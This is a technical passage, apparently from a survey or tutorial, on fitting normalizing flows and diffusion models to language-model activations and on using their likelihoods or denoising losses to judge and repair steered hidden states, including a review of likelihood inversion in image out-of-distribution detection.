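Most flows fitted to activation vectors are fairly small. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) used ten blocks of Glow, a coupling flow that mixes coordinates between layers with a learned linear map. Their activations came from the last hidden layer of image classifiers and had between 512 and 2,048 entries. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) needed only four coupling layers in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*. *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) fitted a far deeper Glow, with four levels of 32 steps each, to vectors of 4,096 entries, the same size as a hidden state in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Fitting it took under 30 minutes on one graphics card.

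Four to ten coupling layers are a sensible start for hidden states, since Cook and colleagues found that the choice of flow design made little difference to detection. At 4,096 dimensions, eight layers whose networks each have one hidden layer of 1,024 units would have about 67 million parameters, compared with about 1.4 billion for the means and loadings of a 32,000-component mixture of factor analyzers. *UniSteer* (2026) uses flow matching instead of coupling layers to model a language model's residual-stream activations. Flow matching trains a network to turn noise into an activation along a continuous path, much as a diffusion model does.

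The log-scales need the tightest control, because the layer exponentiates them. A log-scale of 10 multiplies a coordinate by about 22,000. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio computed each log-scale as a learned factor times a tanh, which levels off for large inputs, and added a small penalty on weight size. If the log-scales are capped at ±2 and each coordinate is scaled four times, it can grow by a factor of at most e⁸, or about 3,000. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) found that restricting the scales to between 0.5 and 1 made a flow more stable without worsening its likelihood on held-out images. Weight decay and dropout are common too. *ResAD++* (2025) used a weight decay of 0.0005, and *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026) used dropout of 0.2.

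### When to stop training

Cook and colleagues found in 2024 that training a flow for longer can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar activations. They fitted a flow to the activations of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and tested whether it could distinguish them from activations produced by pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.961 early in training but had fallen to 0.844 after about a thousand epochs, or passes through the training data. During training, the likelihood of the house-number activations rose along with that of the CIFAR-10 activations. Detection peaked long before the held-out loss began to rise, so waiting for that rise, as is usual, would have meant stopping far too late. Cook and colleagues settled on a single epoch for all their flows.

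Like Müller and Hein, they recommended rescaling every activation vector to length 1 before fitting, which raised the AUROC in the same test from 0.856 to 0.965. Rescaling separates the content of the image from the classifier's confidence in its prediction, which correlates with the vector's length. They also advised collecting activations from randomly altered copies of the images, like those used to train the classifier, to reduce overfitting. For a language model, running more text through the network would serve the same purpose.

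Later work has not settled on this recipe. Lotfi and colleagues kept the rescaling to length 1, but *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) standardized each coordinate separately before fitting NICE to image and text embeddings. The one-epoch rule seems to have had less influence. *ResAD++* trained for 100 epochs. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, which used only two- and four-dimensional data, stopped training when the held-out likelihood had not improved for ten epochs, typically after about 100 epochs in total.

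An epoch is a poor unit for this advice because datasets differ so much in size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through 100 million hidden states covers 2,000 times as many examples. If training uses fresh activations throughout, as it did for Luo and colleagues' diffusion model, the flow has little chance to memorize any of them, but the likelihood of foreign activations could still rise. It is safer to save the flow at intervals, say after 1, 10 and 100 million activations, and to measure the held-out likelihood and the AUROC on some edited states each time. The steering vectors used to choose the stopping point should differ from those used in the final evaluation, or the reported AUROC will be too high.

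Rescaling activations to length 1 hides edits that only lengthen a state, and it also creates a problem specific to flexible densities. The rescaled vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has zero volume, so a flow can keep raising its likelihood by concentrating density more tightly around that surface. This also raises the likelihood of rescaled foreign activations, which lie on the same surface, and may partly explain why both likelihoods kept rising in the CIFAR-10 test. Standardizing the coordinates and recording the length as a separate score avoids this problem.

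### Activations near a lower-dimensional set

The sphere is a mild case of a general problem, which is that the volume term grows without limit as activations get closer to a lower-dimensional surface. Suppose activations with two entries lie close to a horizontal line, with a standard deviation of 1 along the line and ε across it. To match the round base distribution, the flow has to stretch the vertical direction by a factor of 1/ε, which adds ln(1/ε) to the volume term. That is 4.6 nats for ε = 0.01 and 9.2 nats for ε = 0.0001. If hidden states had a standard deviation of only 0.001 in 1,000 of their 4,096 directions, those directions alone would add about 6,900 nats.

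*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this in terms of the bi-Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the map or its inverse stretches the distance between two points. A normal distribution fills all of space in one piece, and a continuous invertible map can bend that piece but can't tear or flatten it. If the data occupy a set that has fewer dimensions, has holes or is in separate pieces, the constant must go to infinity as the flow approaches the data's distribution. If the data are only close to such a set, a good fit still requires a large constant.

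In *SoftFlow*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a flow on points along a curve in two dimensions, and the base vectors failed to spread out over the plane as they should. When they trained Glow and another flow on points from two circles, one inside the other, some of the generated samples formed a line joining the circles. This error is worrying for a realism score because an edited state in the empty gap could pass as normal.

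The likelihood can also become very high while the distribution is wrong. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, call this manifold overfitting. In their simplest example, the data take two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. A model with a narrow peak at each value but the wrong weights, 0.8 and 0.2, has an average log-likelihood 0.58 nats lower than the same model with the right weights. Making both peaks ten times narrower raises it by 2.3 nats. Training can therefore increase the likelihood more by sharpening the peaks than by correcting the weights, and the peaks can be sharpened without limit. A flow that overfits this way might still penalize edits that leave the set where the data lie, but its ranking of states within that set would be unreliable.

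Comparing training and held-out likelihoods won't reveal manifold overfitting, because held-out activations lie on the same manifold and score just as high. It is more informative to plot the base log-density and the volume term separately. If the base vectors follow a standard normal distribution, the base log-density averages −(n/2)(1 + ln 2π), or about −5,812 nats for 4,096 coordinates. If it stays near that value while the total log-likelihood keeps climbing, the volume term is causing the increase. In NICE, if one of the constants Sᵢ heads towards infinity, the data have effectively lost a dimension.

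Extreme stretching also causes rounding errors. Behrmann and colleagues ran images through a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and then back through its inverse. The inverse recovered CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but the reconstruction error was infinite for between 25% and 39% of the images in three other photograph collections, and for every image of pure noise. The problem had not shown up during training. Where the inverse fails, the change-of-variables formula no longer applies, so the likelihood is unreliable. The training objective stabilizes the flow only around its training data, and edited states may well lie elsewhere. Checking that the inverse recovers an edited state is therefore a useful test before trusting its score. Behrmann and colleagues also prove that layers that only shift have a global limit on stretching, while layers that scale do not.

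Adding noise to the training activations is the simplest remedy. Noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate keeps the variance in any direction at or above σ². The noise level acts like the variance floor of a mixture and needs to be checked in the same way, by refitting with more and less noise. Kim, Lee and colleagues drew a new noise level between 0 and 0.1 for each data point and gave it to the flow as an extra input. Their flow reproduced the thin curves that the others had failed to reproduce. Real and edited states should get the same noise level when they are scored.

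Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found that adding noise alone was not enough, so they recommend reducing the dimension first. An encoder g compresses each activation to a shorter vector, a decoder G reconstructs the activation from that vector, and a density model learns the distribution of the short vectors. They prove that this recovers the true distribution if reconstruction is perfect and data and model capacity are unlimited. On handwritten digits, a variational autoencoder, another kind of density model, had an image-quality error of 184 without added noise and 186 with it. Fitting a flow to the compressed vectors of a smaller autoencoder reduced the error to 70.

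Converting the density of the short vectors back to a density on the original set requires another volume term, −½ ln det(J_GᵀJ_G), where J_G is the decoder's Jacobian. With principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, this term is zero unless the components are rescaled. The flow models only the directions that the compression keeps, so an edit along a discarded direction does not change the score, however large the edit is. The score must therefore be supplemented with the distance between the edited state and its reconstruction G(g(x)), compared with the same distance for held-out real states.

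## Fitting a diffusion model and choosing a score from it

Every layer of a coupling flow must be easy to invert so that the likelihood can be computed exactly, which restricts the flow's design. A diffusion model doesn't have this restriction, so it can use an ordinary network. The network is trained to separate activations from random noise that has been mixed into them. Several scores for an edited state can be computed from the trained network, but not all of them are likelihoods.

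### Noising and denoising one activation

Luo and colleagues trained their model by flow matching, which is also the method behind *UniSteer*. Take a standardised activation x, draw a noise vector ε from a standard normal distribution and a time t between 0 and 1, and mix them:

x_t = (1 − t) x + t ε

At t = 0 this is the activation itself, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, x_t moves along a straight line with the constant velocity ε − x. A network u receives x_t and t, but neither x nor ε, and predicts the velocity. Training minimizes the average squared error over activations, noise vectors and times:

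L = E ‖u(x_t, t) − (ε − x)‖²

For example, let x = (1.0, −2.0), ε = (0.6, 0.2) and t = 0.25. The mixture is (0.90, −1.45) and the true velocity is (−0.4, 2.2). If the network predicts (−0.2, 2.0), its squared error is 0.08, or 0.04 per coordinate. The prediction also gives an estimate of the clean activation, x_t − t·u = (0.95, −1.95).

No network can bring this loss to zero, because many pairs of activation and noise produce the same mixture. The loss is lowest when the network predicts the average velocity of all the pairs that could have produced the mixture. A network that always predicts zero has a loss of 2 per coordinate, and the best linear predictor that treats each coordinate separately has a loss of π/2, or about 1.57. A lower loss means the network has learned how the coordinates depend on each other, or that their distributions aren't Gaussian.

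To generate an activation, we start from pure noise at t = 1 and follow the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0 in small steps. This works even though the network predicts only average velocities, because moving a cloud of points at those averages carries the same net probability across any boundary as moving them along the straight noising lines. The cloud therefore has the right density at every t.

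### Log-likelihood from the probability flow

Following the same path forwards from an activation to t = 1 gives a base vector, as in a normalizing flow. The velocity u(x, t) defines this path through the probability-flow equation, dx/dt = u(x, t). Computing a likelihood also requires the volume term, which comes from applying the change-of-variables formula to each small step along the path.

A step of length h moves x to x + h·u(x, t). If J is the matrix of derivatives of u, the Jacobian of this step is I + hJ. Its determinant is 1 + h·tr J, plus terms in h² and higher that vanish as h shrinks. Here tr J, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ, also known as the divergence. The logarithm of the determinant is therefore h·tr J, and the log-density at the moving point falls by that amount. Adding up all the steps gives

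ln p(x) = ln p_base(x(1)) + ∫₀¹ tr J(x(t), t) dt

This is the instantaneous change-of-variables formula, in which the integral replaces the sum of log-determinants used in a coupling flow. For one-dimensional activations with a standard deviation of 0.1, the flow stretches space tenfold, so the integral is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

The trace is the expensive part. Computing all its entries takes one backward pass through the network per coordinate, so 4,096 passes at every step. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, and Järve and colleagues both use a random estimate instead. Draw a probe vector ξ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

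E[ξᵀJξ] = Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ E[ξᵢξⱼ] = tr J

because E[ξᵢξⱼ] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. One backward pass gives ξᵀJ, and multiplying by ξ finishes the estimate. Take a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, so that the trace is 2. The probe (1, 1) gives 3.8 and the probe (1, −1) gives 0.2. Their average is right, but neither estimate is close.

In high dimension this error can hide real differences in the score. If activations were Gaussian, a single normally distributed probe, kept fixed along the path, would add a random error with variance ½ Σᵢ (ln Vᵢ)², where Vᵢ is the variance of the data along the i-th principal direction. With 4,096 directions whose variances typically differ from 1 by a factor of e, the standard deviation of the error is about 45 nats, as large as the natural spread of log-likelihoods among real Gaussian states. Averaging 100 probes reduces it to 4.5 nats.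 Using the same probes for the edited state and its original, and looking only at the difference between their scores, takes much less compute. In the Gaussian case J doesn't depend on the state, so the errors cancel exactly, and for real activations they should cancel at least in part.

The numerical solver also adds error. An adaptive solver chooses its steps so that the estimated error of each one stays below a tolerance. Ding and colleagues set this tolerance at 10⁻⁵ and scored 1,500 image representations per second. The tolerance limits the error per step but not the error in the final log-likelihood. Järve and colleagues took 50 steps of a fourth-order method, which required 200 network evaluations. Cruder solvers can produce large errors. In the one-dimensional example, 20 equal steps of the simplest method give 2.23 nats for the integral, when the correct value is 2.30. Over 1,000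 such directions, the total would be about 70 nats too low. Repeating the calculation won't reveal this error, because it is the same every time. Tightening the tolerance tenfold will reveal it, and the main check is whether edited states keep their rank among real ones.

More computation can't fix errors in the network. Training penalises errors in the velocity, but the likelihood depends on the velocity's derivatives. An error of 0.01·sin(100x) in one coordinate adds at most 0.0001 to the squared error there, but it changes the slope by as much as 1. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate likelihood. Likelihoods from this method are often called "exact", which means exact for the fitted model, up to solver and probe error. The fitted model may still differ from the real distribution.

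### The variational lower bound

We can also avoid derivatives by treating denoising as a chain of small random steps that could have reached x along many noisy paths. The model's probability of x is then the average of a suitable weight over the paths that noising x produces. The logarithm of this average is never below the average of the weights' logarithms, so the latter, which is easy to estimate, is a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

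Let λ be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which for the mixture above is 2 ln((1 − t)/t). In a small step that changes λ by dλ, the model loses ½‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ nats on average, where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. Summed over all the steps, the bound is

ln p(x) ≥ −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ)‖² dλ − D(x) + C

D(x) measures how far the noisiest version of x is from pure noise, and C is the same for every state. With λ between −8 and 8, D(x) is only about 0.7 nats for a standardised 4,096-dimensional state of typical length.

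A network trained by flow matching predicts velocity, but the noise estimate follows directly as ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t)·u. In terms of t, the integral with its factor of ½ becomes

∫ ((1 − t)/t) E‖u(x_t, t) − (ε − x)‖² dt

The weight (1 − t)/t is 9 at t = 0.1 and 1/9 at t = 0.9. The ordinary flow-matching loss weights every t equally, so it isn't a likelihood bound, but you can compute one from the trained network by reweighting the loss. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss matches the bound when the weight is constant in λ, but not under arbitrary other weights.

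Each noise draw takes one forward pass. For exactly Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions, 500 draws spread evenly over λ from −8 to 8 would leave a random error of about 21 nats. Using the same noise vectors for the edited state and the original removes much of this error, as with the probes.

The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood of the random process can differ from state to state, so the two may rank states differently. The random process and the probability flow define the same distribution only if the network is perfect, so with a real network the "lower bound" can exceed the probability-flow value even when the code has no bug.

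### The denoising loss at chosen noise levels

The simplest score is the network's average error on a state at one or a few noise levels. It needs perhaps 20 forward passes per level. It is not a likelihood, and what it measures depends heavily on the noise level.

At t = 1 the input is pure noise, so the best prediction of the velocity is ε minus the mean activation, which is zero after standardising. The squared error is then ‖x‖², the squared Euclidean distance from the mean, which ignores all correlations. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the edits (1, 1) and (1, −1) get the same loss, though the density at (1, 1) is 13,000 times the density at (1, −1).

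At very low noise, the loss depends on the slope and curvature of the log-density around the state, and hardly at all on its value. For example, if two distant clusters have the same shape but one holds 99% of real states and the other 1%, the density in the large cluster is 99 times as high, a difference of 4.6 nats in log-density. But once the noise is too weak to blur the clusters together, a noisy state shows which cluster it came from, and the network's error is the same in both. The loss carries information about the clusters' weights only at noise levels where they overlap, which is why the bound has to integrate over all levels.

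Low noise also causes a problem specific to edited states. The network is trained only on noised versions of real states. An edited state looks much like some of these when a lot of noise is added, but with very little noise it may be unlike any input the network was trained on, so the prediction is an extrapolation. The error is often large in such cases, which helps flag the edit as unlikely, but training doesn't guarantee this.

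Some methods use losses to compare how well different classes or labels fit an activation, which doesn't measure how unusual the activation is in absolute terms. Järve and colleagues compute the loss at the highest noise level for each of the five classes their image classifier ranks as most likely, then turn the five losses into shares that add up to 1. The score is the largest share, so it is high when one class fits the activation much better than the other four, even if none fits it well. *UniSteer* similarly assigns an activation the text label that gives the lowest reconstruction error.

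| Score | Likelihood? | Work per state | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability flow | Yes, of the fitted model | About 200 network evaluations, each with a backward pass per probe | Probes, solver, slope of the velocity |
| Variational bound | Lower bound on one | Hundreds of forward passes | Noise draws, unknown gap |
| Denoising loss | No | About 20 forward passes per noise level | Choice of level |

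For comparing a state before and after an edit, the bound with shared noise seems the best default. It covers all noise levels, needs no derivatives, and lets us record the error at each level separately with no extra computation. The probability flow takes more work, but it is worth using to compare the diffusion model with a mixture or a coupling flow, because it gives log-likelihoods in the same units as theirs.

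### The Generative Latent Prior

The largest published test of diffusion on language-model activations is the Generative Latent Prior, or GLP, from Luo and colleagues. They trained it in a single pass over the billion residual-stream activations from web text described earlier. The denoiser is a stack of feedforward blocks like those in Llama. It has no attention because it models one token's activation at a time. The noise level t scales a gate in each block. Luo and colleagues found early on that the network had to be wide compared with the activations, and they made it twice as wide as the activations.

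For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, they trained four denoisers with 0.5, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters. The largest has more than twice as many parameters as the Llama model itself. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they trained one denoiser with 3.4 billion parameters. Every run fit on a single A100 graphics card, and the longest took 5.6 days.

On the smaller Llama, the loss fell smoothly with compute C, measured in arithmetic operations:

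L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

The floor of 0.52 is the estimated loss with unlimited compute. Each 60-fold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and this floor. For the 3.3-billion-parameter denoiser, the formula gives a loss of about 0.76, well below the 1.57 of a predictor that ignores dependence between coordinates. So the network has learned a lot of structure and would learn more with more compute. The floor is an extrapolation, though, and Luo and colleagues fitted the curve only to the smaller Llama.

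They also trained one denoiser on all 16 layers of that Llama, with each activation's layer as an input. It was somewhat worse at the middle layer than a denoiser trained on that layer alone, but it would suit someone who edits at several layers.

People can look at a generated image and see whether it is any good, but they can't do that with a vector of 4,096 numbers. Luo and colleagues therefore used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means m and covariances S of two samples:

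‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

They drew 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones. Because the samples are finite, even two sets of real activations have a distance above zero, which sets a floor. For comparison, they used reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, which had an advantage because it started from real activations, while GLP started from pure noise.

| Source of activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
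|---|---|---|
| Real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Largest GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

GLP came closer than the autoencoder in both cases, and on the smaller Llama each larger denoiser improved on the last. Plots of the two main directions of variation showed no clear difference between real and generated activations after about 20 sampling steps. Luo and colleagues call the samples near-indistinguishable from real ones, but this overstates the match for the larger Llama, where GLP's distance is more than twice the floor and not far below the autoencoder's.

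Their other check, the replacement loss, measures how much worse the language model predicts text when GLP's outputs replace its real activations. They mixed each real activation with noise at t = 0.5, denoised it in 20 steps, and put the result back into the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The Llama's loss rose by 0.051 with GLP and by 0.198 with the sparse autoencoder. On the chat version of the same Llama, which neither was trained on, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222. GLP's small increases show that it restores most of the information the Llama uses to predict text. But half of each mixture was still the original activation, so this tests denoising near real activations, not the density GLP assigns to them.

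### Repairing steered states

Luo and colleagues used GLP mainly to repair steered states, not to score them. The repair applies the same operation as the replacement test to a state that already includes the steering vector. Mixing in noise blurs the details damaged by the edit, and denoising replaces them with ones typical of real activations. The coarse shift towards the concept mostly survives. Starting at a higher t corrects more but preserves less of the edit.

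They tested the repair on three kinds of steering and had a language model judge how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. They steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama along 500 random features of a sparse autoencoder, and its chat version towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. In these two tests, repaired steering expressed more of the concept at the same level of fluency. With the evil persona, for example, fluency was 34 out of 100 at a strength of 2.0 without the repair and at 3.0 with it.

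When steering toward positive sentiment, text steered at 1.6 times the average activation length with repair was as fluent as text steered at 1.2 times without it. One unrepaired continuation kept repeating "I was a very good student". On the smaller Llama, denoisers trained with more compute gave better results, and the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation.

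These results make it likely that GLP has learned roughly where real activations lie, but they don't show that any score computed from it can distinguish edited states from real ones. Luo and colleagues mention that possibility only under future work. They note that diffusion loss has been used to measure how typical an image is, and suggest that high loss under GLP "might similarly flag unusual or out-of-distribution activations".

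### Does the loss rise on steered states?

In the closest test so far, *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained GLPs on activations from ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They trained their main denoiser, which had 80 million parameters, on 500 million activations from the smallest ESM-2 model, each with 320 entries.

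They steered activations towards greater hydrophobicity, the tendency to repel water. After adding the steering vector, they scaled every activation back to its original length so that extra length could not explain the result. The average loss rose steadily with steering strength, from 0.869 without steering to 1.743 at the strongest setting, where the vector was 64% as long as a typical activation. One repair pass lowered it to 0.944.

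This result is encouraging because the loss behaved as a measure of distance from real activations should. But it compares only averages, for one property in one small model. An average can double while many edited states still score within the normal range, and AUROC depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. The fall in loss after repair is weaker evidence than the rise before it, because the same model produced and scored the repaired activations.

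Other results from the same study show that a good score may guarantee little. Hinjos and Urcelay built whole proteins by masking 10% of the amino acids, steering and repairing the activations at those positions, letting ESM-2 fill the gaps, and repeating this 30 times. When they ran the finished proteins through ESM-2 again, the activations were no more typical with repair than without it. With the steering strength set to zero, repair also raised hydrophobicity whether the starting proteins were low or high in it, while the same loop without repair moved both groups towards the middle. Pulling activations towards high density can therefore change the concept that the researcher is studying.

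For ordinary language models, there seems to be no published test of whether GLP's loss separates steered states from real ones. Later work has used related quantities for other purposes. Lek and colleagues train a model to describe an activation in words, and reward it when the description helps a diffusion model denoise that activation. The reward is the integral from the variational bound, taken over λ from −8 to 8. On three open models, this reward produced descriptions about as useful as an older reward did, with fewer unsupported claims. But they always compare different descriptions of the same activation, so terms that depend only on the activation cancel. A realism score needs those terms because it compares different activations.

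### Judging the fit without looking at samples

A Fréchet distance near the floor is necessary for a good fit but not sufficient, because it compares only means and covariances. The single Gaussian fitted earlier to two clusters at −3 and 3 has the same mean and variance as the data, so its Fréchet distance from them is zero, even though it assigns higher density to the gap between the clusters than to their centres.

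For Llama too, a single Gaussian with the mean and covariance of a large sample should score close to the floor of 2.60, far better than GLP's 5.93, but nobody would call it the better model of activations. The Fréchet distance is useful for catching gross failures, such as a denoiser that produces too little variety, but not for deciding which of two reasonable models has the better density.

Hinjos and Urcelay report the distance divided by its floor, because the raw value depends on the size and scale of the activations. Their best models for two versions of ESM-2 had distances of 2.58 and 1,227, but ratios of 2.4 and 3.9. The larger Llama's GLP has a ratio of 2.3. Hinjos and Urcelay also use 1,000 sampling steps, because with few steps the distance mostly reflects errors in the sampler.

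Lek and colleagues also compare the spread of real and generated activations separately inside and outside the 64 directions of greatest variance. The comparison exposed a failure in an earlier version of their method, which used the energy score as its reward. The energy score favours samples that lie close to the real activation and far from each other. As the average prediction improved, the samples lost their spread in the remaining directions, outside the top 64. This would be a serious fault in a realism score, because a small edit should stand out most in those remaining directions.

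A fitted distribution can also be too wide, as both models were in *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026). The paper predicts the average activation over a language model's answer from its activations while reading the prompt, and compares a Gaussian with a flow-matching network of 353 million parameters. On held-out chat prompts, the energy scores were almost equal, at 0.0669 for the Gaussian and 0.0675 for the network. But the Gaussian's samples had 1.53 times the variance of real answers, and the network's had 1.30 times, which the energy score alone would not have shown. The near tie is also a reason to fit the simple model first.

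The average log-likelihood of held-out activations, computed from the probability flow, is a more direct test of the density. It can compare mixtures, coupling flows and diffusion models, as long as they all use the same standardised coordinates. If a diffusion model with billions of parameters doesn't clearly beat a mixture of factor analyzers on this measure, there is little reason to trust its finer distinctions between activations. But held-out activations are all real, so their average log-likelihood doesn't measure the density where edited activations end up.

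Checking a diffusion model's log-likelihoods point by point requires data whose density is known, such as samples from a fitted mixture of factor analyzers. One can train a second diffusion model with the same settings on a large sample from the mixture, then compare its log-likelihoods with the mixture's exact values. The comparison should include both fresh samples and points moved by the steering vectors of interest. If the two disagree by more than the drop in log-likelihood that an edit typically causes, the first model's scores for real activations are probably at least as inaccurate, since real activations are harder to model than samples from a mixture.

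## Evidence that foreign inputs can receive higher likelihood than real ones

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that a normalizing flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs. This failure is called likelihood inversion. It showed that Bishop's rule of treating low-density inputs as suspect, which machine-learning researchers were still recommending in 2017, can fail completely.

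### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a density model on one image dataset, then scored its training images, held-out images from the same dataset, and images of the same size from a different dataset. They paired CIFAR-10 (small photographs) with SVHN (house numbers), and FashionMNIST (clothing) with MNIST (handwritten digits). Their main model was a Glow flow small enough to fit on one graphics card.

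They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. Each pixel value has 256 possible levels, so a model that gave them equal probability would score 8.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images, same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
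| Foreign images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One constant image | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value between held-out photographs and SVHN house numbers comes to about 2,290 nats per image. Training and held-out photographs differ by only 0.078 bits per value, so overfitting can't explain the gap. A few extreme images can't explain it either, since histograms showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood.

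The constant image for CIFAR-10 was plain mid-grey, and its log-likelihood was about 6,100 nats higher than the average held-out photograph's. Random pixels scored far lower than any real dataset. Low likelihood therefore identifies some foreign inputs, but an input with almost no content can score higher than every real one.

Other datasets and models gave similar results. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces assigned higher likelihood to SVHN images than to faces. One trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihood to SVHN by a wide margin and to CIFAR-10 by a small one. A PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder showed the same inversion on both of the main dataset pairs.

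The inversion disappeared when Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the training and test datasets. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave lower likelihood to FashionMNIST. Reversing the score, so that high likelihood marks an input as foreign, therefore does not fix the problem in general. It would detect SVHN images with the CIFAR-10 model but miss CIFAR-10 images with the SVHN model.

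They also tested some possible causes. Of the two terms in the flow's log-likelihood, the base log-density was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. They therefore trained a Glow with the same volume term for every image, and SVHN still scored higher. A fixed volume term helped Abu Zaid and colleagues detect faults from activations, but it did not prevent inversion here.

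Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. By contrast, the flow that Cook and colleagues fitted to activations detected SVHN images well at first and then got worse. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

Other researchers found the problem at about the same time. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), by Hyunsun Choi, Eric Jang and Alexander Alemi, independently reported the result for Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich found that an improved PixelCNN also detected outliers unreliably.

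### Reversed ranking, overlap and hard tasks

Average likelihoods alone don't show how often a detector would be wrong. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.064 for using Glow's likelihood to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers. As Kim and colleagues explain in their work on tabular data, this means that if we pair an image from each dataset, the SVHN image has the higher likelihood about 93.6% of the time. If both sets of scores followed normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the SVHN average would be about 2.15 standard deviations above the CIFAR-10 average.

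An AUROC so far below 0.5 shows that the likelihood separates the two datasets well but ranks them in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.7 is a much milder problem. Foreign inputs then usually score lower than real ones, as they should, but the two distributions overlap. Kim and colleagues object to calling such overlap counterintuitive, because any AUROC below 1 would then count as this kind of failure.

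A low AUROC can also mean that the task is hard for every method. To check for this, Kim and colleagues compare the likelihood with other detectors on the same data. They count a failure as counterintuitive only if enough of the other detectors do better and the smallest of their leads exceeds a set margin. CIFAR-10 against SVHN clearly qualifies, because other methods reach AUROCs above 0.90. A dataset of yeast measurements does not qualify, even though the flow's AUROC is below 0.5, because only 7 of 13 other detectors beat the flow, one by just 0.0002. Most of the 13 also scored below 0.5.

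The comparison is sensible, but the rule about the narrowest lead is too lenient. The flow would pass if a single detector beat it by only 0.0002, even if all the others beat it by a wide margin. The median lead would be a better test. For edited hidden states, an AUROC of 0.45 on a very small edit is weak evidence of inversion if simpler scores are also close to 0.5.

### The second-order analysis

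Nalisnick and colleagues traced the inversion to the means and variances of the datasets. Near a point x₀, a smooth log-density is approximately

ln p(x) ≈ ln p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient at x₀, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-density curves. Suppose the real and foreign datasets both have their mean at x₀. When we average over either dataset, the gradient term vanishes and the last term becomes ½ tr(HΣ), where Σ is the dataset's covariance matrix. The difference between the two averages is then

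E_foreign[ln p] − E_real[ln p] ≈ ½ tr(H (Σ_foreign − Σ_real))

If the log-density curves downwards in every direction, the dataset that clusters more tightly around the shared mean gets the higher average log-likelihood. In the earlier narrow bell curve example, H is −1 and the variances are 0.01 and 1, so the formula correctly gives a lead of ½ × 0.99 ≈ 0.5 nats.

For images, Nalisnick and colleagues simplified the formula by using the Glow with a fixed volume term and by ignoring correlations between pixels. Only the variance in each colour channel then matters. Scaling pixel values to between 0 and 1 and adding up the variances over all pixel positions gives these totals:

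| Colour channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 59.2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 53.6 | 68.1 | 14.5 |

The predicted lead of SVHN over CIFAR-10 is

(1 / 2σ²) × (12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the base distribution and each a depends on the flow's weights. If σ and all three a's were 1, the lead would be 33.3/2 ≈ 16.7 nats. Nalisnick and colleagues did not fill in the a's, so the formula predicts the direction of the gap but not its size. Because squares can't be negative, SVHN comes out ahead whatever the weights are.

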